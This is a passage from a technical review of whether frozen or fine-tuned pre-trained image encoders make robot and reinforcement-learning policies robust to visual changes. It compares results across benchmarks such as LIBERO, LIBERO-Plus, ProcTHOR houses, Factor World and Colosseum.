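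A low learning rate serves a similar purpose by keeping each update to the encoder small. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, varied the learning rate of a DINOv2 encoder in a task where a simulated robot hand had to bring an object into a target pose. They trained the policy by imitation and kept its action-generating part frozen. When the pose had to be accurate to 1.5 centimeters, small encoder updates improved success. Large updates reduced it, most of all with 500 demonstrations, the smallest number in that comparison. Updating the encoder helped less consistently when a 5-centimeter error was acceptable.

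This pattern suggests that training on the task can add some precision that pre-trained features lack, but that aggressive training on little data does more harm than good. But the experiment didn't include appearance shift, so it doesn't show that a low learning rate preserves robustness.

A third safeguard is to train the head before the encoder, which was the method that did best under shift in Kumar and colleagues' image-classification tests. It is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because the agent's data and value estimates keep changing. The first stage also requires reinforcement learning on frozen features, which did worse than learning from scratch in Arnold and Sha's tests on a jumping game.

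### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on LIBERO

In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, fine-tuning DINOv2 worked better on LIBERO than freezing it. The paper also tested a ResNet with two sets of starting weights. All the policies learned by imitation and used the same kind of network to generate actions.

| Encoder | Starting weights | During policy training | Average success |
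|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Fine-tuned | 97.0% |
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Frozen | 77.2% |
| Vision transformer | Random | Trained | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet classifier | Fine-tuned | 74.5% |
| ResNet-34 | Random | Trained | 82.1% |

These numbers measure ordinary task success, not robustness to visual shift, and they come from a single training seed. But each figure averages 2,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between the first two rows.

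The policy with the frozen encoder already learned how to read DINOv2's features through a trainable attention module, which condensed the patches before they reached the action generator. This module was similar to AFA but used 48 queries per camera. Learning how to read the features was therefore not enough to match fine-tuning in this policy. The ResNet results also show that pre-training doesn't always help, even when the encoder remains trainable.

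### Preserving encoders in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies built on models pre-trained on images and text. Training on robot demonstrations teaches them to output actions, but it can also degrade what they learned earlier. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to prevent this and included a separate test of familiar tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

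MiniVLA-OFT has two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, whose outputs go to a language model. SigLIP learns from captioned pictures, as CLIP does. The policy was trained by imitation for SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces real robot setups.

| Treatment of the pre-trained parts | Training conditions | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Freeze both image encoders | 20.0% | 20.0% |
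| Freeze DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Freeze SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.3% |
| Freeze the language model only | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Pull all weights back equally | 26.5% | 6.7% |
| MAPS | 30.0% | 32.0% |

MAPS lets every part of the model change but pulls the weights back toward their pre-trained values. The pull is strongest in the first image layers and declines steadily to zero in the last language layers. Suppose an update would increase the distance between a layer's weights and their pre-trained values from 1.00 to 1.25. When MAPS applies its correction, full strength returns the distance to 1.00, half strength reduces it to 1.125, and zero strength leaves it at 1.25.

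Freezing DINOv2 alone did as well in new surroundings as MAPS, a more elaborate method. The comparison also shows little gain in robustness itself, because most of the policies that did better in new surroundings did better in training conditions by about the same amount. The equal pull, however, doubled success in training conditions but roughly halved it in new surroundings. The first column averages four tasks and the second only three of them, so the two are not perfectly comparable.

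Results for MiniVLA-VQ, a version of MiniVLA that outputs actions as discrete codes, are better evidence of robustness. MAPS lowered its success rate in training conditions from 44.0% to 42.5% but raised it in new surroundings from 37.3% to 48.0%. For the much larger OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate stayed at 23.0% in training conditions and rose only from 16.0% to 18.7% in new surroundings.

Huang and colleagues also tested MAPS on a real robot arm that had to stack one cup on another. With MAPS, the arm succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the original cups, but only two of ten when the cups' colors changed and the instruction was updated to match. With plain fine-tuning, it failed every attempt in both conditions.

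Unlike in the compact-policy study, freezing the encoder helped on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks. Freezing both image encoders of another VLA raised its success in training conditions from 83% to 92%, while freezing its language model instead cut success to 29%. The size of the network behind the encoder may explain the difference between the studies. A VLA's language model has many trainable layers that can extract what the task needs from fixed features, whereas the compact policy had only a small attention module and a single-block action generator. The two studies also differ in tasks and encoders, so comparing them can't establish that network size is the cause.

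Other evidence on VLAs is also mixed. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which freezing the vision encoder lowered task success. They found that end-to-end training brings scenes that require similar arm movements closer together in feature space, and that freezing the encoder prevents this. They analyzed ordinary task success rather than performance under visual shift.

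*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) constrains the features instead of the weights. During fine-tuning, an extra loss keeps features from the model's middle layers close to those of a frozen vision model. The weights can move far from their starting point as long as the features still match. The extra loss improved success under unfamiliar conditions by up to 10% relative to plain fine-tuning, which would mean a rise from 50% to 55%, for example.

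The same study found that OpenVLA, a VLA trained on robot data, had lost much of its original ability to recognize traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. It recognized colors about as well as before. This helps when an instruction names a color, but the policy can also rely on color when it shouldn't.

*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) keeps a frozen encoder beside a trainable one and gives the policy both sets of features. The method duplicates the encoder if the model starts with only one, or freezes one of them if it starts with two, much as in the DINOv2 row of the table. The original features remain available, but the policy may ignore them if the trainable encoder provides an easier cue in the training scene.

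The connection between encoder and policy can matter more than the choice of encoder. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) connected frozen encoders to two released VLAs through a small trained layer and measured how well the models predicted demonstrated actions on unshifted LIBERO images. On one set of tasks, SigLIP had 4% less error than DINOv2 in the smaller model, but DINOv2 had 4% less in the larger one. Connecting each model's own encoder through the new layer raised the error by about 50% in the smaller model and roughly halved it in the larger one.

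### The risk of overfitting

An obvious objection to the third view is that every trainable part gives the policy another way to depend on its training scene. This is a serious concern for the encoder. Full fine-tuning did poorly in the MiniVLA-OFT comparison and cut MVP's success by more than half in experiments by Hansen and colleagues.

The objection is weaker for AFA. The module has 1.77 million trainable parameters, about three times as many as the plain policy head. To check whether size explained the gains, Tsagkas and colleagues enlarged the plain head from 0.6 to 1.65 million parameters, but it still did worse than AFA under shift. What the parameters allow the policy to do matters more than their number. AFA can ignore an image region by giving it a low weight, whereas a plain head receives a summary in which the regions are already mixed.

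*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* also found that a trainable module can help by restricting what reaches the policy. On LIBERO's tests without distribution shift, passing on all 256 patches from each camera gave 83.2% success, while condensing them to 48 vectors with learned queries gave 97.0%.

But learned attention favors whatever predicts the right action in training, including accidental cues. A motionless tabletop helps little in choosing the next action, so the module can ignore it without performing worse in training. A robot's shadow moves with the arm, and AFA still gave it some attention when trained on iBOT, an encoder that combines masked-patch prediction with self-distillation. Moving the lamp would move the shadow without moving the arm. The timer in Sonic the Hedgehog could also attract attention if it helps predict the right action in training.

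This risk may be greater in reinforcement learning. The cloned policies learned from at most 4,375 images per task, while the agents in PIE-G's main tests trained for 500,000 steps against one background. Training AFA with PPO or DrQ-v2 in a scene with a moving but irrelevant cue would show whether the module learns to ignore the cue or rely on it.

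## Which visual changes frozen encoders withstand

Supporters of the three views have mostly tested different visual changes. PIE-G had its largest lead with busy video backgrounds, each kind of augmentation did best when the test resembled it, and AFA helped with new table textures, lighting and clutter. Many benchmarks also change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell why a policy failed. Srivastava and colleagues addressed this in their object-finding experiments by changing one factor at a time in each house.

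### Altering a house one factor at a time

The experiments used five houses from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes. The smallest has 128 positions where an agent can stand and the largest has 681. Each house has one fixed goal: a bed in three houses, a refrigerator in another and a television in the last. The researchers kept a fifth of the positions out of training, drew 25 starting poses from them, and used the same 25 in every altered version of the house.

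They altered six factors: the materials of walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky; the goal object; the other objects; and clutter, which meant adding two to eight small items. To change an object, they replaced it with a different model of the same type, such as another bed. They confirmed in the simulator that each altered house had the same reachable positions and the same number of goal objects as the original.

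The study compared eight types of agent. Five learn with PPO: one from pixels, one from pixels with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and one each from frozen I-JEPA, MAE and DINOv2 features. The other three also learn a model of the environment: DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn their own encoders, and a version of TD-MPC2 that uses frozen DINOv2 features. The study trained 200 agents for 300,000 steps each, using five random seeds for each type in each house.

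| Agent | Training house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | Plus new objects | Plus clutter (full shift) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from pixels | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 31% |
| PPO, augmentation | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 37% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 28% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 43% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 72% |
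| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 82% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 55% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 81% |

Freezing an encoder was not enough to make PPO robust. Compared with training from pixels, DINOv2 more than doubled success under the full shift, I-JEPA did somewhat better, and MAE did slightly worse. Only DINOv2's advantage was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The MAE and I-JEPA networks have the same architecture, but the DINOv2 network is larger and learned from more images, so the study can't show which of its differences from the other two matters.

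DreamerV3 has the highest retention in the table, but five of its 25 runs never learned the task properly. Among the runs that learned it, TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 retained about 19 percentage points more than DreamerV3 before the clutter was added. Earlier studies disagree about whether frozen encoders generally help agents that learn a model of the environment.

### Surfaces and goal objects

The next table gives success when only one factor changes. It leaves out runs in which the policy failed to learn the training house, and the goal-object column covers only the four houses that had a suitable replacement object.

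| Agent | None | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from pixels | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| PPO, augmentation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
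| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

New surfaces reduced performance by far the most on average, while changes in clutter and lighting barely mattered. PPO trained from pixels did particularly badly when the goal object changed. All three frozen encoders reduced this problem, perhaps because they had learned from pictures of many different beds and refrigerators. Pre-training is not the only way to avoid it, though, since DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also coped well with a new goal object after learning from pixels in the same single house.

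A second series of tests changed the surfaces last. With clutter, lighting, sky and all objects changed, PPO's success was 0.44 from pixels, 0.58 with MAE, 0.64 with I-JEPA and 0.80 with DINOv2. New surfaces then reduced these scores to 0.29, 0.25, 0.37 and 0.66. Whether MAE appears to help therefore depends on whether the test includes new surfaces.

Augmentation also helped with only some factors. PPO trained with color changes did better than plain PPO under a new sky and with a new goal object, but not with new surface materials. Random hue and saturation changes can imitate the effect of a new sky, which mostly alters the color balance inside the house, but they can't imitate the new patterns that new materials can bring.

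The size of a visual change is a poor predictor of how much it hurts performance. To measure size, Srivastava and colleagues made a histogram of the pixel values from all 25 starting views for each color channel, then calculated how far the values had to move, on average, to turn the original histogram into the new one. A new goal object shifted the colors by only about one gray level on a scale of 0 to 255. In one of the bed-finding houses, the success rate of pixel-trained PPO fell by 41 percentage points with the new bed but by 14 with new surfaces, which shifted the colors by about 71 gray levels.

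Repaints of very different sizes could reduce success by almost the same amount. The 71-level repaint reduced the average success of the eight agent types from 0.94 to 0.62, and an 8.5-level repaint in the television house reduced it from 0.94 to 0.63. A histogram does not capture where the changed pixels are or what they show.

Every frozen-encoder agent received the plain average of the patch features. Walls, floors and ceilings dominate this average because they fill most of the view, which may add to the surface problem. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that learning where to look, the idea behind AFA, could help, but they did not test it.

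### What training in one house leaves open

Each agent trained in a single house where the goal never moved, so it could partly memorize the goal's location and use the walls as landmarks. Repainting the walls would then remove information about the agent's location as well as change the house's appearance. An encoder that ignored wall color would remove the same landmarks from the start of training, so the policy would have to find other cues. The experiments can't separate the effect of losing landmarks from the effect of the changed appearance.

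Results also varied widely between houses. In the smallest house, PPO from pixels scored 0.79 under the full shift and PPO with DINOv2 scored 0.78, so the encoder gave no advantage there. In another house, the scores were 0.04 and 0.22, and no agent type succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Since each house had only one repaint, it is unclear whether the house or the choice of materials made the task so hard.

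Training in several houses could change the results, because an agent that has seen beds against many walls may be less likely to rely on any one wall. In the platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues, training with just three background colors removed most of the performance loss. The ProcTHOR results show the advantage of a frozen encoder when the task's training images lack this variety, and the advantage may be smaller when the images are more varied.

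### Factor-by-factor tests of robot arms

Researchers had already tested visual factors separately in robot manipulation, mostly with imitation learning. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a real robot trained by behavior cloning to pick up objects. Its training data contained more than 115,000 human demonstrations of various tasks. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractor objects, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

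Patterned paper hardly affected success when it covered the wall behind the workspace, but the same paper cut success by more than a third when it covered the table under the objects. As with the new bed in ProcTHOR, the location of a change mattered more than its pattern.

The same study introduced Factor World, a simulated benchmark with 11 adjustable factors. Policies that used R3M or CLIP features did well in the training environments but still had a large generalization gap for many factors, though CLIP improved on a network trained from scratch when objects had new textures. More varied demonstrations had a clearer effect, as going from 5 to 100 training environments cut the largest gap for any single factor from about 0.4 to less than 0.1.

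*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay et al., 2024) varied 14 factors across 20 simulated tasks, again using behavior cloning. Changes in object color, light color, texture and camera position harmed policies with frozen R3M or MVP encoders most. Clutter barely harmed the MVP policy, perhaps because its encoder had learned from crowded real scenes, but it considerably harmed two policies that built three-dimensional models of the scene and had no pre-training on real images.

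Pumacay and colleagues attribute the color sensitivity of the R3M and MVP policies to end-to-end training on color images. This can't be right, because both encoders were frozen and only the layers after them learned from the task. Either the frozen features changed with color or the later layers were too sensitive to small changes in those features. The study also used only one training seed per method, so small differences between factors are unreliable.

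Lighting was among the most harmful factors in Pumacay and colleagues' benchmark but one of the mildest in ProcTHOR. Pumacay and colleagues chose new light colors at random, while the ProcTHOR test mostly made rooms brighter or darker by a few gray levels. A claim that an encoder withstands new lighting is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how the lighting changed.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to vision-language-action models with a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. All the models below except OpenVLA had success rates above 85% on the original LIBERO tasks.

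| Model | Original | Background | Lighting | Camera | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 92.5% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 24.8% |

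These models contain pre-trained image encoders, but the benchmark doesn't compare frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones, so it can't show whether freezing helps. It does show that a model can handle new backgrounds and still fail when the camera moves. Appearance alone can't explain the poor results from new starting poses, since the arm also has to follow a different path.

### How changes combine

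Adding up the losses from single changes poorly predicts their joint effect. For PPO from pixels in ProcTHOR, the separate losses add up to 0.94, which would leave it with no success, but the full shift reduced success by only 0.64. The sum can count the same failed attempt twice, for example once because the bed looks different and again because the walls do.

Multiplying retention rates allows for this. Let s₀ be success in training conditions, s₁ and s₂ success under two separate changes, and s₁₂ success under both. If the changes act independently,

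s₁₂ / s₀ = (s₁ / s₀)(s₂ / s₀).

Applied to all six single-factor scores, this rule predicts a success rate of about 0.26 for PPO, close to the observed 0.29. For TD-MPC2 it predicts 0.67, but the agent reached only 0.54. These predictions are rough because the goal-object score comes from only four houses, but they suggest that some changes hurt TD-MPC2 more in combination than the rule predicts. This could happen if the agent has backup cues, such as being able to find the bed by either its frame or the wall behind it, and fails only when it loses both.

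Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes. Their measure, which they define through probabilities among successful attempts, simplifies to

Δ = (s₀s₁₂ − s₁s₂) / (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)².

It is negative exactly when the policy does worse than the multiplication rule predicts, and it was consistently negative in their tests. Xie, Lee and colleagues found a more favorable pattern in Factor World. For 16 of 21 pairs of changes, success under both changes was within 6% of success under the harder change alone, so the easier change had almost no further effect.

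One likely reason for the difference is that the Factor World policies had trained in several environments with different textures, lights and positions, while each ProcTHOR agent had trained in only one house. A policy that will encounter several changes at once needs a test that combines them. In the Colosseum benchmark, applying all factors together reduced every tested policy's success by at least 75%.

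### Camera viewpoint

Moving a camera can change which action is correct for a given image. If a camera one meter from a cup turns by 10 degrees, the cup shifts in the image about as far as if it had moved 18 centimeters sideways, since tan 10° ≈ 0.18. A policy trained only with the old camera angle will reach about 18 centimeters to the side of the cup.

On a plain table, moving a cup and turning the camera could produce almost identical images but require different actions. No encoder can tell from the image alone which change occurred. In block MDP terms, the same observation comes from different states in different environments, so a single decoder can't be right in all of them. The policy needs more information, such as a view of the robot's base, a second camera or the first camera's measured position.

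Results on LIBERO-Plus fit this account. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy with a frozen vision-language model and a small network that chooses the actions. The policy scored 88.1% under image noise, the highest of all compared models, but succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) averaged 87.8% over all seven kinds of change but reached only 60.9% under camera changes, so a high average can hide a serious weakness.

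A second camera, on the robot's wrist, partly explains the better camera scores in the LIBERO-Plus table. The benchmark moves only the external camera, so some apparent robustness to viewpoint comes from having another view that didn't change. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When the researchers replaced the external image with a black one, three models that also had wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

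Frozen features also change with viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested frozen vision transformers on outlining objects from unfamiliar angles. The DINO family did best, but every encoder did worse from these angles. The test did not involve a robot, and even with perfect outlines, a policy would still need a way to convert image positions into arm movements.

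Training on more viewpoints makes policies much more robust to camera changes. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), policies trained from a single view succeeded in 7.5% of attempts from random viewpoints, and adding artificially generated views recovered about 57% of the lost performance. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) raised success under LIBERO-Plus camera changes from 16.8% to 79.8% by training the policy on the same states seen from additional cameras. Adding a training objective for consistent actions across views raised success to 87.2%, without lowering it from the original camera.

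Other methods give the policy more information about geometry. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, use depth measurements and the known position of the camera to calculate where each image patch lies relative to the robot's base. They feed these positions into the attention layers by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. For one coordinate, the contribution of a pair to the attention score is

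|q||k| cos(φ + ω(x_q − x_k)),

where φ is the original angle between the two pairs, ω sets the speed of rotation, and x_q and x_k are the positions of the gripper and the patch. The score depends on the distance between gripper and patch along that coordinate, which stays the same when the camera moves.

The policies learned by imitation from randomly placed cameras. On a cabinet-opening task, the new method opened the door to 64.4% of the angle the expert reached. A policy that received the camera's geometry as a separate input reached 39.5%, and one that redrew the scene from standard viewpoints reached 52.8%. The new method also did best at placing a can, but did slightly worse than the redrawing policy at an assembly task. The test cameras came from the same range as the training cameras, so the results show that a policy can learn to handle many views, which is easier than handling views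 outside that range.

Nakura and colleagues also compared frozen DINOv2, fine-tuned DINOv2 and other encoders within the same policy. The choice of encoder mattered less than keeping all the patch features or expressing their positions relative to the robot, so whether to freeze the encoder seems secondary for camera changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) changes the policy's output instead, expressing actions in a local frame that depends on the observation, and reached 69.7% under LIBERO-Plus camera changes.

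### Physics, goals and misleading cues

Some changes would make a policy fail even if changes in appearance had no effect on its encoder. For example, a robot that pushes a 1-kilogram box with a force of 6 newtons will move it across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, because friction can resist at most 4.9 newtons. If the box looks the same but weighs 1.5 kilograms, friction can resist up to 7.4 newtons and the box doesn't move. The encoder produces the same features before the push in both cases, so the policy pushes with the same force. It can detect the extra weight only from images taken after the push begins, and it must have learned to respond by pushing harder.

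The return bound given earlier doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the same action has the same consequences in both scenes. The Colosseum benchmark includes changes in friction and mass, but its results don't show how these changes affect frozen encoders, because the R3M and MVP policies couldn't perform the tasks involved even under normal conditions.

A new goal creates a different difficulty. The ProcTHOR agents receive only images and no instruction, so an agent trained to find the bed cannot tell that it should now look for the refrigerator. Vision-language-action models do receive instructions but may not use them. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, which was in the same scene, and made similar changes to other tasks. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the models often still acted on the original object.

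OpenVLA-OFT achieved 81.5% success with reworded instructions. On one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks, it did about as well without any instruction, so its apparent robustness to rewording there came from ignoring the instruction.

The head can also rely on the wrong cue even when the encoder supplies the right one. For example, an encoder might output the exact positions of a cup and the gripper. If the cup is always 20 centimeters in front of the gripper's starting position in the demonstrations, the head can learn to move the gripper 20 centimeters forward and ignore the cup. Moving the cup 5 centimeters then makes the robot miss by 5 centimeters, however stable the features are.

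LIBERO-Plus reports signs of this behavior. Several models did almost as well after the researchers added distracting objects, but much worse after they moved the target object. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the targets usually were. Models evidently still rely on some wrong cues after training with more visual variety. Training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised one OpenVLA-OFT model's score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but raised its score with new starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

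The misleading cue may bypass the image encoder. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that several LIBERO policies relied heavily on readings of the robot's own position. Hiding those readings sharply reduced the policies' success, but retraining from images alone recovered much of the loss. The policies could have used the images from the start, but had learned to rely on the position readings because they were easier to use.

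Tu and colleagues trained an image-only policy to estimate the positions and orientations of the gripper and relevant objects as it learned to act. This raised the success rate under unfamiliar external viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4% in simulation, with smaller gains when objects and scenes changed. The extra task encourages the network to represent geometry, which copying actions from a fixed camera doesn't do.

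Training on varied images alone may not remove a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained one policy on augmented images with a method designed to discourage shortcuts and another on the same images with ordinary behavior cloning. The first did better under all four kinds of visual change tested. Its average success under these changes was 12.5 percentage points lower than on the original tasks, while OpenVLA-OFT's was 37.6 points lower, though OpenVLA-OFT did better on the original tasks.

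### Deliberately chosen perturbations

A policy's average success under new paint or random noise is a poor guide to how it handles images altered to mislead it. If a feature adds up n pixel values with equal weight and each value changes by a small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the feature typically moves in proportion to √n. An attacker who chooses the directions can make all the changes add up, so the feature moves in proportion to n. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so the chosen change moves the feature about 388 times as far as a typical random one. Real encoders are more complicated, but experiments on image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents have repeatedly found that small chosen perturbations do far more harm than random noise of the same size. A public encoder makes such perturbations easier to find, because anyone can study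 how its features respond without access to the robot. Freezing keeps those responses exactly as published, so one perturbation may affect many policies built on the same encoder, although the resulting actions still depend on each policy's head.

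## Which pre-trained encoders are robust, and whether this can be predicted

Varied pre-training does not seem to make every encoder robust. In the ProcTHOR experiments, frozen DINOv2 features helped PPO far more than I-JEPA or MAE features did. A robotics team therefore needs to know which encoders are robust to visual change, ideally without training policies on all of them.

### Encoders designed for robots

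In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 frozen encoders (ten vision transformers and five ResNets). They trained policies by behavior cloning on ten tasks, such as opening a microwave, turning a knob and hammering a nail, with 10 demonstrations per task. Five tasks were in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen, and five were in Meta-World. They used three random seeds and two camera angles per task, which gave 60 policies per encoder.

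The researchers tested every policy in its training scene and in ten altered versions with new lighting, new textures, or one, three or nine extra household objects. This gave 9,000 evaluations under shift.

Four of the encoders came from robotics research: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. In the training scenes, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard image encoders, though R3M had an advantage because the study used R3M's demonstrations and policy training method. Under shift, the best of the four ranked seventh among the 15 encoders, and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs did better than R3M and MVP. The success rate of the smaller version of MVP, which was trained on images of people handling objects, fell from 39.86% to 6.63%, retaining 17% of its original value.

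Tsagkas and colleagues later found the same pattern for R3M. It was among the best of their 14 frozen encoders in the training scenes, with a success rate close to 80%, but among the weaker ones under new lighting and table textures.

This may be because the robotics encoders learned from barely altered images. R3M and VIP used only random crops in pre-training, and MVP used no augmentation. As well as cropping images, DINO and MoCo blurred them and changed or removed their colors. Burns and colleagues conclude that augmentation matters more than whether the pre-training images have labels. Consistent with this, Hansen and colleagues found that encoders pre-trained with color jitter were more robust.

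Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. The supervised vision transformer that beat R3M and MVP used only crops and flips. DINOv2 was trained with much the same augmentations as DINO and on over 100 times as many images, yet it did worse both in the training scenes and under shift. The DINOv2 network in this study was a small model trained to imitate the full-sized one. DINOv2 was the best encoder in the ProcTHOR houses, so a ranking from one set of tasks is a poor guide to another.

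Evidence on architecture is also weak. Six of the seven best encoders under shift were vision transformers, but so were two-thirds of all the encoders in the study. A random ordering would put at least six vision transformers in the top seven about 18% of the time. In matched comparisons, the DINO and supervised vision transformers were much more robust than their ResNet counterparts, but the two MoCo encoders were about equally robust. The supervised pair differed in more than architecture, because the vision transformer was also trained on the outputs of a larger network.

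Tsagkas and colleagues found that the encoder's architecture had little effect on success under distribution shift. In their tests, success depended mostly on whether the encoder had been trained to fill in masked patches. This held only when the policy processed the encoder's features with their attention module, AFA, so the robustness of these encoders depends partly on how the policy uses their features.

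### Pre-training images

Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, kept the pre-training method the same and varied the images. They trained MAE encoders on a million images from each of five collections:

- ImageNet
- Ego4D, first-person videos of daily life
- Kinetics, YouTube clips of many human actions
- 100 Days of Hands, YouTube clips of people handling objects
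- RoboNet, pictures of robots moving objects around in bins

They also tried mixtures of the five. They fine-tuned each encoder by behavior cloning on at most 50 demonstrations per task, so their results concern starting weights rather than frozen features. On a real arm, the tasks were stacking blocks, pouring almonds and loading a toaster. The tests used new positions, and the pouring and toaster tests also used unfamiliar objects.

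| Pre-training images | Average success, simulation | Average success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 41% |
| Ego4D | 74% | 28% |
| Kinetics | 69% | 44% |
| 100 Days of Hands | 67% | 38% |
| RoboNet | 65% | 30% |
| Equal mixture, 1 million | 72% | 41% |
| Equal mixture, 2 million | 73% | 41% |
| Equal mixture plus 1 million from 100 Days of Hands | 74% | 60% |

Dasari and colleagues conclude that the variety and balance of the images matter more than their number. Neighboring frames in an Ego4D video are nearly identical, and RoboNet's images come from only a few laboratories, so both datasets have limited variety even though they look most relevant to robots. Doubling the size of a mixture drawn equally from each dataset did not improve performance on the real robot.

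The real-robot averages have standard errors of about 7 percentage points, so the 13-point gap between ImageNet and Ego4D could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference is stronger when the three internet collections are combined, since they average 41% against 29% for Ego4D and RoboNet, and the researchers found the same order with a contrastive method. The 60% result is less reliable than it looks because it is the best of several mixtures.

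Pre-training data and method also interact. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with five existing methods on 241,000 images from each of four sources: ImageNet, photographs of everyday scenes, captioned web pictures and Ego4D. They froze the encoders and trained policies by behavior cloning on 13 simulated manipulation tasks. The policies received the patch features through a trainable attention module similar to AFA.

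DINO and iBOT beat MAE, and usually did best when trained on ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object. All three struggled to learn good features for manipulation from crowded scenes. When Wen and colleagues increased the data to over a million images, DINO and iBOT often got worse at manipulation, while MAE improved. The researchers suggest that DINO and iBOT learn to treat similar pictures alike and, with more data, discard details a robot needs for grasping. MAE keeps those details because it has to reconstruct pixels.

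This is another example of the conflict between invariance and information. The researchers didn't alter the appearance of the test scenes, so the features that made DINO worse at grasping might still have made it more robust to changes such as new paint.

Their own method, SlotMIM, groups patches into objects and applies contrastive learning to the groups. For manipulation, it worked best when pre-trained on first-person video. When policies trained by imitation had to find objects in simulated houses, the version pre-trained on four million scene images succeeded in 62.0% of attempts, compared with 48.4% for the version pre-trained on 1.28 million first-person images. The scene images also gave better results, 69.8% compared with 65.4%, when reinforcement learning agents had to reach the place shown in a photograph. The two sets differ in size as well as content, but because the better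 set changed between manipulation and navigation, a single pre-training set is unlikely to be best for both.

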